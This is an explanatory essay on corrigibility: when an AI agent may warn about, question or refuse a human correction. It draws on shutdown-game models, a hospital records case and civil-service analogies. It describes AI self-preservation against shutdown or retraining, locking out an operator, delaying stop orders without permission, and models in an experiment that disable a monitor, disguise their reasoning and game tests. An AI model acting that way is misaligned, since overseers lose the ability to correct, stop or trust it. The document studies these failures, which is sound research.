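# When a corrigible AI agent should object to a human correction

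## What does it mean to object to a correction?

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to let authorised people stop, redirect or modify it without resisting or manipulating them. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, while a person checks only occasionally, if at all. Training may leave an agent with a wrong goal or a bad habit that nobody has noticed, and people need to be able to correct it afterwards.

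People can make mistakes when they correct an AI agent. An operator may halt a job at a bad time or undo sound work, and the agent may have information that would have changed the operator's mind. Without fighting the operator, the agent can comply silently, comply and say that the order looks like an error, ask for an answer before complying, or openly decline to take part. The definition of corrigibility sets limits on what the agent may do, but it does not settle which of these responses the agent should choose.

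### The conditions of 2015

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technical sense of "corrigible". It calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the incentives a rational agent has to resist. An agent that maximises some goal can have these incentives without malice or fear of death, because it will usually achieve more of its goal if it stays switched on and keeps that goal. Both shutdown and retraining would therefore be losses by the agent's own measure, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

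Soares and colleagues set four minimum conditions for corrigibility. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, so, for example, it may build new agents only if they are corrigible too.

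Soares and colleagues set five demands for an agent with a single shutdown button: it should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause the press, build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise do its ordinary job. The third demand matters because designers might reward the agent for shutting down. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping the button unpressed, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, if necessary by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues found no goal that met all five demands. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has since given a formal solution for a game with an off switch. In that solution, deference to the human outranks everything else the agent values.

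The ban on manipulation bears most directly on objections, because an objection is an attempt to change the overseer's mind. Soares and colleagues modelled one sort of manipulative act as follows. Let *d* be what the agent would do by default and *m* the manipulative act. Let V measure how well an act serves the agent's ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and P the probability that somebody does. Then

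V(*m*) < V(*d*) and P(press | *m*) < P(press | *d*).

The two inequalities mean that the agent gives up some of its own work to make the correction less likely. An honest warning can fit both, because it takes time to send and may lead the operator to think again. Soares and colleagues noted that such acts can be innocent, as when an agent goes to extra trouble to make a subordinate system corrigible and thereby reassures the programmers. They offered no test for telling the innocent acts from the others.

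A workable test is how the agent tries to influence the overseer. An objection openly gives the overseer true and relevant reasons and leaves the decision to them. An attempt to frighten, flatter or mislead the overseer fails this test even if the correction was a mistake. Designers cannot rely on penalties to make an agent pass it, though. Soares and colleagues expected that an agent that still wants to escape correction, and is only penalized for lying, would look for ways to change the programmers' beliefs without meeting the definition of deception.

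### Corrigible and obedient

In ordinary English, an incorrigible person does not change in response to criticism. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI system to an employee, whose employer can end the contract if the employee proves incorrigible. The equivalent for an AI system is shutdown, but that is also one of the corrections the system might resist, which is why the technical definition emphasizes it.

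A corrigible agent owes deference only to particular people, so it has no duty to obey a thief who gets hold of the operator's keyboard. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, refers to changes by "authorized parties", and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, to changes requested through designated channels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, with a "submissive" one that follows any instruction, including malicious ones.

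Corrigibility concerns corrections more than tasks. An agent may refuse to write a defamatory letter and still let its overseer switch it off. *Human Control* (2023) says corrigible agents should "judiciously follow, and not try to undermine, human instructions", which lets them use judgement in following instructions but rules out any attempt to undermine them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company's statement of how its Claude models should behave, likewise distinguishes corrigibility from "blind obedience".

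Corrigibility also requires some things that obedience does not. A corrigible agent reports a broken off switch without being asked, while a merely obedient one waits for orders. In Paul Christiano's 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, a corrigible system helps people find and correct their mistakes in building it, stay informed about what it is doing, and avoid unpleasant surprises. On that reading, warning that an order will have a bad side effect is part of being corrigible. The 2015 conditions permit such a warning but do not require it, because the duty to notify covers only broken safety measures. So an agent that silently watches its operator make an expensive mistake may meet the 2015 conditions without being corrigible in Christiano's sense.

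Neither obedience nor corrigibility guarantees a good result. Corrigibility keeps people in control, but they may use that control badly. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent can defer to the human, not interfere with its off switch and tell the truth, and still leave the human worse off in expectation.

### What people correct

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) says that research has concentrated on two kinds of correction, turning a system off and changing its reward function (the formula that scores its behaviour). For agents that do office or hospital work, it helps to distinguish four kinds of correction.

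The simplest correction is to stop the agent, and someone can usually start it again. A person can also reverse the agent's work, for instance by restoring files it deleted. Replacing its instructions leaves it running with a different task or under different limits. Changing the agent itself covers retraining and permanent shutdown.

How useful an objection is depends on the kind of correction. When an operator stops or reverses a job, the agent often knows the state of the work better than anyone and can contribute facts, such as that a file is half written or that a department already relies on the new figures. When new instructions arrive, the useful objection may be only a question about how they fit with the old ones. In retraining, an agent with a flawed goal will sincerely judge that replacing the goal is a mistake, because it evaluates the replacement by the goal it has. The overseer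 therefore learns little from its opinion on whether the retraining is a good idea. The agent may still know something useful, such as an error in the training data, which the overseer can check without trusting the agent's values.

### The patient-records case

Suppose a hospital has an agent move patient records from an old database to a new one in batches. Partway through a batch, an operator with full authority orders the agent to stop at once. Stopping immediately would leave 3,000 records unreadable, but if the agent took 40 seconds to finish the batch first, all of them would be readable.

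The operator may not know that a batch is half finished, or may know of a danger that the agent cannot see. Perhaps an intruder is copying every record that reaches the new database, or the new system is attaching allergies to the wrong patients. Then the harm continues during each of the 40 seconds, and the operator may have already decided to accept 3,000 unreadable records. The agent cannot tell these situations apart because in both it receives only an order to stop, with no reason given.

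Soares and colleagues discussed a similar case, in which an agent has begun to put up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. They asked whether it should let go of its heavy machinery immediately, which might endanger people nearby, and whether it should take down what it has built, which would keep parts of it running for hours or days. They left both questions open and concluded that it is hard even to define "shut down" for an agent with work in progress. The hospital operator's "at once" sounds clearer, but the operator may have said it without knowing about the batch.

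The agent has five possible responses.

| Response | What the agent does | What happens to the 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Stops at once and sends no message. | They are unreadable, and the operator may not know it. |
| Comply and object | Stops at once, then reports the damage and says that 40 more seconds would have prevented it. | They are unreadable, and the operator knows it. |
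| Object and wait | Reports what stopping would do, asks whether to stop or finish, and keeps the batch running until the operator answers. | The operator's answer decides, if it comes within 40 seconds. |
| Refuse | Says openly that it will not break off the batch, and leaves the operator's own off switch working. | They become readable unless the operator uses the switch. |
| Resist | Reports that it has stopped and carries on, or locks the operator out until it has finished. | They become readable, whatever the operator wants. |

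Corrigibility rules out resistance. The other four can all be compatible with it because the operator can still find out what the agent is doing and impose the correction, though some may fit less well than others.

The agent stops as the operator asked, whether it then objects or stays silent. An objection after the stop comes too late to save the batch, but it lets the hospital warn the wards and start repairs, and the operator only has to read it. Silence makes sense mainly when the operator plainly knows the consequences already.

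Waiting to accept a correction until someone answers the objection is more delicate. In law, an objection that delays a measure in this way has *suspensive effect*. Complaints against administrative decisions in Austria generally have this effect. Rajal, Klein and Üblagger (2025), in *Public and Administrative Law 2025*, give the reason for this rule: before the legal position is clear, a possibly unlawful decision should not have consequences that are hard or impossible to reverse. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the opposite default. Under Article 278 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), an action before the Court does not suspend the contested act, but the Court may order a suspension if it thinks the circumstances require one.

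The Unified Patent Court, which hears European patent disputes, also treats suspension as the exception. Mondaq's *CoA, July 10, 2025, procedural order concerning an application for suspensive effect* lists two examples of grounds that may justify it: the decision is manifestly wrong, or the appeal would lose its purpose without a suspension. The court asks whether the appellant's interest in keeping things as they are outweighs the other side's interest. The hospital agent could fairly argue the second ground, since an objection that arrives after the stop can no longer save the batch. But it cannot weigh the two sides' interests because it cannot see the operator's reasons.

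In all of these systems, a statute or a court grants the suspension, and complainants cannot grant it themselves. Likewise, a corrigible agent cannot grant itself a delay. It can wait and remain corrigible if its overseers have decided in advance which objections may delay which corrections, and if the operator can end the delay just by telling it to proceed. An agent that delays a correction without this permission has begun to choose which corrections take effect.

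Suspending a correction also causes a problem when the correction is an order to stop. If a homeowner appeals against a demolition order and the order is suspended, the house stays up. If an agent objects to deleting some files and waits, the files stay where they are. But an agent that waits before stopping keeps acting. In the hospital case, if the operator needs a minute to reply, the agent will have finished the batch by then, and it will have avoided the correction only because nobody answered its objection in time.

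Refusal makes the most sense when the agent is ordered to do something. If the operator told the agent to delete the old database before anyone had checked the new one, the agent could openly decline and leave the operator free to delete it themselves. The agent should decline before it starts, since Anthropic compares the model to a surgeon who should turn down a doubtful operation rather than walk out halfway through.

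Refusing an order to stop without obstructing it is much harder. An agent that does nothing has complied, so to refuse it has to keep working. It can claim to "tolerate" the correction only if the operator has another switch that works immediately, and even then the claim is strained. With other corrections too, an agent's refusal leaves people free to act only if they can manage without it. Soares and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation. If nobody else can carry out a retraining, an agent that declines to help has in practice prevented it.

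An agent can resist a correction openly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, sorted the behaviour of models in a simulated research project into compliance, refusal, covert sabotage, and a category for models that blocked or altered the work without authority and then told the team. Telling the team is better than hiding the act, since people can then undo the damage, but the act is still not an objection, because the model has already imposed its own decision. The hospital agent would do the same if it locked the operator out for 40 seconds and announced that it had done so. The agent might be right about the records, but the operator would have no way to check while locked out, and no way to stop the agent if it were wrong.

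## Why would a corrigible agent ever object?

A corrigible agent will not stand in the way of a correction, but it still has a reason to object to one. When it leaves a decision to a person, it depends on that person deciding well, and it can improve the decision only by telling the person what it knows. How far an agent would act on this reason depends on why it defers, and researchers have tried several ways of making agents defer.

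### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models deference as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action and does not know exactly how much it is worth to the human. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

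The robot's only aim is to benefit the human. Let U be the action's worth to the human, positive or negative. If the robot acts, it expects E[U], the average of U over everything it thinks possible, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, a rational human will allow the action only when U is positive, so the robot expects E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot has no reason to object when the human switches it off, since a rational human does so only when the action would have done harm. This reasoning holds even if the robot is highly confident in the action.

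Waiting helps only if the robot has some doubt about U. As the robot becomes more certain of U, the advantage of waiting shrinks towards zero, and a robot that is sure the action is good loses by waiting if the human might wrongly stop it. The human's choice must also depend on U. If the switch went off at random, as when lightning strikes the robot, waiting would never beat the better of the other two moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

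For humans who sometimes make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of human judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow how good the action really is. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human intervened at random. An honest objection can increase π′, because a human who knows what an action will do is more likely to allow a good one and stop a bad one.

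### What an objection can be worth

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise. If the agent acts, it expects

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.

If it defers to a perfect judge, who always stops the bad action and never the good one, it expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, the good action goes ahead in only 80% of cases and the bad one slips through in 20%:

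0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4.

So deferring silently to this judge is worse than acting. Now let the agent tell the judge honestly what it knows, and suppose this raises the judge's accuracy to 95%. Deferring then yields

0.95 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 20 = 8.975,

which beats acting. For a judge with accuracy *q*, deferring is worth 10.5*q* − 1, so it overtakes acting when the judge is right about 90.5% of the time.

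The same threshold determines what the agent should conclude from a correction. If the 80% judge stops the action, the probability that it was bad rises from 5% to only about 17%, and an agent that cared only about the payoff would still prefer to go ahead. If the 95% judge stops it, the probability rises to 50%, which makes the expected value of going ahead −5, so the agent should prefer to stop.

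A corrigible agent has given up the option of overriding the judge, so it compares a payoff of 7.4 without an objection to 8.975 with one. Objecting is worthwhile if the delay and the demand on the judge's attention reduce the payoff by less than 1.575. In the original game, the robot cannot object because it can announce its plan but cannot give a reason. If it can give reasons, objecting is allowed and often valuable, but the game does not require it. The payoff also gives the agent a motive to persuade as well as inform, because pressing the judge into approving everything would yield 8.5.

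The arithmetic rests on strong assumptions. The agent's 0.95 must be right, and +10 and −20 must be the human's real gains and losses. It also assumes that the judge errs equally often about good and bad actions, that asking has no downside, and that the exchange happens only once. Finally, it assumes that switching off leaves everyone where they were, but in the patient-records case an immediate stop makes 3,000 records unreadable. An agent with a flawed goal would do the same sum with the wrong numbers and be just as confident in the result. That is a good reason to want an agent to defer even when its own sum favours acting.

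*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a robot the different aim of preserving people's ability to attain their own goals. If such a robot expects people to make mistakes, it has reason to ask them for confirmation. If it can, it will also make binding commitments about how it will respond to certain commands, because people plan better when they know how it will react. A rule agreed in advance about which objections may delay which corrections would be such a commitment.

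### Obeying people who make mistakes

In the off-switch game, the human judges a single action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction, in which a human gives a robot one order after another and the robot decides each time whether to follow it. The human knows what they value but sometimes gives the wrong order. A blindly obedient robot carries out every order, while an inferring robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the human values and does whatever is best by that estimate.

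Milli and colleagues proved that the robot that best infers what a human wants never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. In the long run, the inferring robot follows an order only when it is the best one available. Its advantage over the obedient robot eventually becomes largest when the human is error-prone, but takes longer to develop because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the human wants. All of this advantage comes from disobeying, since a robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders.

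These proofs assume that the robot knows what sorts of things the human might care about. When Milli and colleagues left something that mattered to the human out of the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant considerations instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They concluded that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

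They also found a way to tell when the robot's model may be flawed. Suppose the robot always adopts the values that make the human's orders so far most probable. With a good model, it should nearly always follow the first order, because almost any order makes sense under some set of values. If it wants to disobey the first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. In the patient-records case, an agent whose model left out data theft might find no plausible values that explain stopping halfway through a batch. It should take that as evidence about its own model as well as about the operator.

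The robot in this study can only obey or disobey. A corrigible agent must comply with a correction, but it can still object, which may recover part of the value lost through blind obedience. A mistaken objection also does much less harm than mistaken disobedience. If the hospital agent stops copying, questions the order, and hears from the operator that an intruder is copying the records, it has learned what its model lacked. The study therefore supports allowing objections, but it also gives a reason to be suspicious of an agent that finds its orders senseless from the start.

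### When each side knows something

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their game, the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. The agent sometimes does best by acting without asking the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and both have the same payoff.

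In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the deletion program it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
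|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running its program but cannot say which program it has. The human should then refuse on version 1.0, where the program is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an expected payoff of 1. The agent and human do better if the agent runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. The expected payoff rises to 7/4 because the old program does little harm on the wrong system and the human no longer blocks it on the right one.

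Although the human makes no mistakes, the agent bypasses them, only because it cannot tell them what it has seen. If it could name the program, the human would approve only the two combinations that work, and the payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that can communicate everything it observes can leave the decision entirely to the human without any loss.

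Garber and colleagues proved that adding limited communication never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, but that it can make the agent defer less. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An operator knows which of three servers is live, an agent knows which of three patches is ready to install, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
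|---|---|---|---|
| North is live | +4 | −2 | +5 |
| South is live | −2 | +4 | +5 |
| West is live | −10 | −10 | −1 |

If the agent can only send a bare request for permission, it should always ask, and the operator should agree unless West is live. The average payoff is 14/9, or about 1.56. If the agent can add one of two code words to its request, the best plan uses one word for patch 1 and the other for patch 2, so that the operator can approve patch 1 only on North and patch 2 only on South. Because no word is left for patch 3, a request about it would mislead the operator, so the agent installs it without asking. The average payoff rises to 17/9, or about 1.89, but the operator can no longer block patch 3 when West is live. With a third word, the agent would go back to asking every time, and the payoff would be 2.

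A corrigible agent should not install patch 3 on its own authority, even if the average payoff favours it. But the example matters for how objections are designed. If an agent can only raise a warning flag or choose from a short menu of complaints, it will be unable to report some of what it knows, and in those cases it may do better by its own measure if it doesn't ask. Free text is safer in this respect because the hospital agent could report in one sentence what stopping now would do to the records and how soon the batch would be finished. The operator, who may know about an intruder, could then decide using both the report and their own knowledge.

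Other simple remedies can also backfire. Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less. Their model assumes that asking for human feedback doesn't itself lower the payoff, that the game lasts one round and that the human is rational. Under these simplifying assumptions, full reporting improves the payoff and removes the agent's reason to bypass the human.

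### Corrigibility as the only goal

In all of these models, the agent defers because deferring serves the human's interests as the agent understands them. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that this is a sound basis for deference. Harms thinks that even an agent that knew exactly what its overseer wanted should not pursue it unless the overseer directed it to. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI models with the one overriding goal of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control them. They argue that any other goal, however benign, would give a model a reason to resist being switched off.

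An agent that cares about finishing the migration would like its objection to succeed, while one that cares only about keeping the operator in control has a reason to inform the operator but no reason to prefer any particular answer from them.

Potham and Harms want a corrigible agent to ask for advice before decisions that are irreversible or ambiguous. If told to maximise a company's profits, it would ask over what period and by what methods, and whether it should flag harm to outsiders. Sometimes it may act first and report afterwards. If it finds a refrigerator door open, it closes the door, because the overseer can easily reopen it but can't recover spoiled food. It then tells the overseer, who may have had a reason for leaving the door open.

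In one of Harms's other short cases about warnings, an agent running a factory notices that a toxic by-product is building up. It expects the overseer to order it to ignore the problem, but it still reports the danger, the options and their likely consequences, and leaves the decision to the overseer. In another, the overseer tells the agent to also answer to a friend. The agent warns that this seems a very bad idea, checks that the overseer is sure, and then complies. A warning is close to required in cases like these, because an overseer who does not know the consequences of an order has less control over what happens.

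Harms treats shutdown differently. In one case, the overseer orders an indefinite shutdown. The agent briefly considers a warning, but judges that the overseer already understands the consequences and shuts down without protest. It recognises that its hesitation might come from a flaw. In another case, the overseer tells an agent to stop halfway through painting a car, and the agent starts putting the brushes away while asking whether to stop at once or clean up first. The question is reasonable, since wet paint can make a mess that is hard to undo. But by starting the clean-up before it gets an answer, the agent delays stopping for a few seconds without permission. That may be harmless with paintbrushes, but the hospital agent could use the same reasoning to justify finishing its batch.

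Potham and Harms are much stricter about refusal. They give a model examples of corrigible and incorrigible behaviour. One of the incorrigible examples is an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. They count this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than its overseer's control. On this view, a corrigible agent may warn and ask again, but it may not refuse on moral grounds of its own. For protection against harmful orders, Potham and Harms rely on oversight of the people in charge and on technical limits that block certain harmful acts whoever orders them. Their definition of corrigibility is narrower than the ordinary one, under which an agent can decline a task and still accept every correction. Their approach also puts a great deal of trust in the overseers and the technical limits.

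There is little evidence on whether developers could train such an agent. After a conversation with Harms in October 2025, the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, with no benchmark, training run or paper testing it.

Harms has since changed the proposal's answer to what any agent waiting for a reply should do if nobody can answer. In the original case, the agent's overseer dies, and Harms first thought the agent should leave a note, finish any order already in progress, and shut down. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) now thinks it more corrigible for the agent to become passive, which means it would stop acting on the outside world but continue to listen and think. If the agent is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily while it can still hear them. Harms offers this as a best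 guess and mentions a recent debate with someone whose position is close to the earlier one. One argument for shutdown is that a passive agent with a flawed goal can go on making plans.

Harms was writing about an agent with no overseer, but the same idea would help when an overseer is slow to reply. An agent that has objected to an order to stop could halt its work and wait for an answer. In the hospital case, halting would lose the batch permanently. But the agent would never treat the operator's silence as permission to continue.

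### Goals that accept updates

Potham and Harms would remove every goal except corrigibility. Hudson instead starts with almost any goal and changes how the agent earns reward for it, so that the agent no longer gains by avoiding updates. An update here means a change to the agent's goal, including a shutdown, that people request through designated channels.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid to reach a target. On the way it passes a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, but it can first detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to the target and refusing any shutdown is worth 10 to the agent, pressing the button first is worth 9 because of the detour, and going straight while accepting shutdown is worth 6. If designers forbid only refusal, the agent will press the button.

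Hudson's construction begins by letting the agent refuse updates at no cost. The detour to the button then becomes pointless, since refusing is cheaper. Next, the agent gets the reward it would have expected if it had refused, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. In symbols,

reward = Q(action, while refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts them,

where Q is the predicted long-run value of the action under the original goal and δ is the bonus. If δ is 0.1, going straight while accepting shutdown now earns 10.1, going straight while refusing earns 10, and the detour earns at most 9.1. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and it cares only about that immediate reward, so a later change of goal takes nothing away from it.

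Hudson proved that this works for any goal that does not directly value keeping itself unchanged, and that it does not reduce performance before an update arrives. The agent also has no incentive to prevent people from interrupting an action partway through. Unlike the off-switch game, this construction does not require an agent that already tries to serve human interests. Harms (2026) awarded Hudson's paper $14,000 in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* and called it perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though not a huge leap.

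Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which was possible only by exploiting flaws in the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When their instructions told them only to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The transformed goal made the models accept being caught and shut down, but they still cheated on the tests in about 92% of cases.

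Under this construction, the agent is rewarded as though it could refuse every update without penalty, so it gains nothing by talking its overseer out of one. If writing a warning takes any time or effort away from its task, the construction discourages the warning just as it discourages the detour to the button. The agent would therefore accept a mistaken retraining without objecting, unless its original goal gave it some other reason to speak. If it went out of its way to object without such a reason, its developers should suspect that the training had failed to remove its interest in preserving its goal.

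This protection has a gap when the agent can prevent an update at no loss to itself. Hudson points out that the construction does not strictly discourage such actions, and recommends making it at least slightly disadvantageous for the agent to disrupt the update process. Sending the overseer a line of text takes the agent almost no effort, and it may be enough to stop an update.

Under Hudson's approach, any reason for the agent to keep people informed has to come from its original goal. Developers who want warnings would therefore have to reward them as part of the agent's work. They would also have to give an accurate warning the same reward whether or not the overseer changes course. Otherwise, the agent would again have an interest in the outcome of the correction.

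## When must a subordinate object and then obey?

A developer who wants an agent to warn its overseers and still obey them is asking what governments and employers have long asked of people. Under German civil service law, the British rules on public spending and American labour arbitration, a subordinate can object to an order but must then carry it out. These systems differ in who hears the objection and in whether the subordinate can wait for an answer before obeying.

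### Remonstration

German civil servants must carry out their superiors' orders, but they are also fully and personally responsible for the legality of what they do. When an order seems unlawful, they must follow a procedure called remonstration. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act sets out the rules for federal officials, and section 36 of the Civil Servants' Status Act has almost identical rules for state and local officials.

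Suppose a superior tells an official to issue a building permit that the official believes the law forbids. The official must raise the doubt with that superior without delay. If the superior stands by the order and the official still has doubts, the official must take them to the next superior up. If the next superior confirms the order, the official must issue the permit but is no longer responsible for its legality. If the official asks for the confirmation in writing, the superior must provide it.

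Remonstration is a duty, and a culpable breach of duty is a disciplinary offence. An official who breaches a duty intentionally or through gross negligence must also compensate the state for the damage. An official who stays silent about an order remains responsible for it, whereas objecting removes that responsibility if the order is then confirmed. Once the second superior has confirmed the order, the official cannot delay it by seeking out a third.

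The duty covers only doubts about legality. If an order is lawful but foolish, the official still has a general duty to advise superiors but gets no second hearing. Most objections an AI agent might raise would be to lawful but foolish orders. In the patient-records case, breaking off the batch is harmful, but nothing suggests it is illegal.

An official does not have to obey a confirmed order to do something that violates human dignity, or to commit a crime or regulatory offence that the official can recognise as one. Once a superior has confirmed an order, the official must carry it out even if it is unlawful, provided it neither violates human dignity nor requires an offence.

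The structure of Section 63 implies that a disputed order is normally suspended, although the section does not say so. The official's duty to carry out the order arises when the higher superior confirms it, and emergencies have a separate rule. If delay would be dangerous and the higher superior cannot decide in time, the immediate superior may demand that the official act at once. The official must then obey, with the same exceptions and the same release from responsibility. Immediately afterwards, the official may demand written confirmation from the superior who gave the order.

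German law is stricter when the order concerns the official's own position. Under section 54 of the Status Act, neither an administrative objection nor a lawsuit suspends a transfer or secondment, so the official has to move while the challenge is pending. An authority may also ban an official from carrying out official business for compelling reasons, but the ban lapses after three months unless the authority has started proceedings against the official.

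This distinction is useful for AI agents. An official who contests a transfer has a personal stake in the outcome, and an office would be hard to run if staff could keep their posts just by suing. An agent that objects to its own retraining has a similar stake, since the retraining could change its goals. Its overseers can hear the objection without letting it delay the retraining. For an emergency shutdown, they could copy the three-month rule by setting a deadline for reviewing the decision while the agent stays off.

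Bavaria's general office rules, the *AGO*, set a simpler procedure for paperwork. Staff who draft a document on instruction are responsible only for drafting it as instructed, and may record their disagreement in a note in the file. Nobody has to answer the note, but anyone who later investigates the decision can find it.

### The border instruction of 2025

In May 2025, one day after taking office, the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, gave the Federal Police an order that many lawyers considered unlawful. He told them to apply a national rule that allowed them to turn back asylum seekers arriving from another EU country. They could still let in people who were recognisably vulnerable.

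The dispute was about the EU's Dublin Regulation, which sets the procedure for determining which country is responsible for an asylum claim. Critics argued that Germany had to follow this procedure before turning anyone back. The federal government relied on a treaty exception for public order and internal security in *Zurückweisung von Schutzsuchenden* (Bundesregierung, 2025), a written answer to opposition members of parliament. In October 2024, under the previous government, the same ministry had told one of those members that direct refusals were legally possible in only a few situations.

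The police union GdP (2025) told officers that nobody must hold them responsible for following the minister's instruction if a court found the refusals unlawful. The union considered only the federal government responsible. But section 63 does not automatically protect officers. They remain responsible for the legality of their acts until they have raised their doubts and a superior has either confirmed the order or invoked the emergency rule.

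In June 2025, the Berlin Administrative Court ruled in three interim decisions that Somali asylum seekers had to be allowed across the border for the Dublin procedure. Dobrindt kept the instruction in force. The law professor Till Patrik Holterhus explained in Verfassungsblog's *The Rule of Law Depends on Administration With Integrity* (2025) that the rulings bound the authorities only in those three cases. He thought a formal objection was enough for officers as long as the law remained in doubt. But as the illegality became clearer, it became more likely that both the officers and the minister could be liable. If so, an officer should not treat a confirmation as permanent protection.

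The refusals continued, and the Bundesregierung's *Zurückweisungen an den Binnengrenzen im Jahr 2025* (2026) counted 996 between 8 May and the end of 2025. By March 2026, eleven main proceedings and eight interim ones were pending. Apart from the three Berlin decisions, the cases listed in that document had ended without a ruling on whether such refusals were lawful. Several closed by agreement, and one application failed because the person had not asked for asylum. The government had said in its *Rechtmäßigkeit und Belastungen von Grenzkontrollen und Zurückweisungen an den Binnengrenzen* (2025) that it complied with final court decisions.

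Remonstration could do little to change this policy, because the order came from the minister and an officer's immediate superiors had to follow it too. Remonstration works best when one superior has made a mistake that another can correct. These superiors could confirm the order, which settled who was responsible, but only the minister or the courts could change it. An AI agent's escalation channel has the same weakness if it leads to someone who cannot change the original order.

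### Ministerial directions

In Britain, the most senior official in a government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public money. Ministers decide policy, and they may want to spend money in a way the accounting officer could not defend. The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, sets out what the accounting officer should do in that case.

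The accounting officer must ask for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction, if the minister insists on a proposal that fails any of four tests:

- **Regularity:** the spending would go beyond the department's legal powers or what Parliament and the Treasury have authorised.
- **Propriety:** it would breach Parliament's procedures for controlling spending, or the standards Parliament expects.
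- **Value for money:** another proposal, or doing nothing, would be a better use of public money.
- **Feasibility:** there is serious doubt that the department can carry out the plan properly, sustainably or on time.

The accounting officer first explains the problem to the minister, who may change the plan. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the accounting officer asks for the direction. The minister may give it orally but must quickly confirm it in writing. The accounting officer then has to carry it out without further argument.

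The accounting officer also sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The Comptroller normally informs the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending. The committee does not blame the accounting officer for the decision. The department publishes the direction, but may delay this if the matter has to stay confidential.

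A recent example is Britain's plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. In April 2022, the Home Office's accounting officer, Matthew Rycroft, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he could not conclude the plan would be value for money because there was not enough evidence that it would deter people from crossing the Channel. Patel issued a direction, arguing that the lack of reliable estimates should not delay a policy that might save lives, and the Home Office went ahead.

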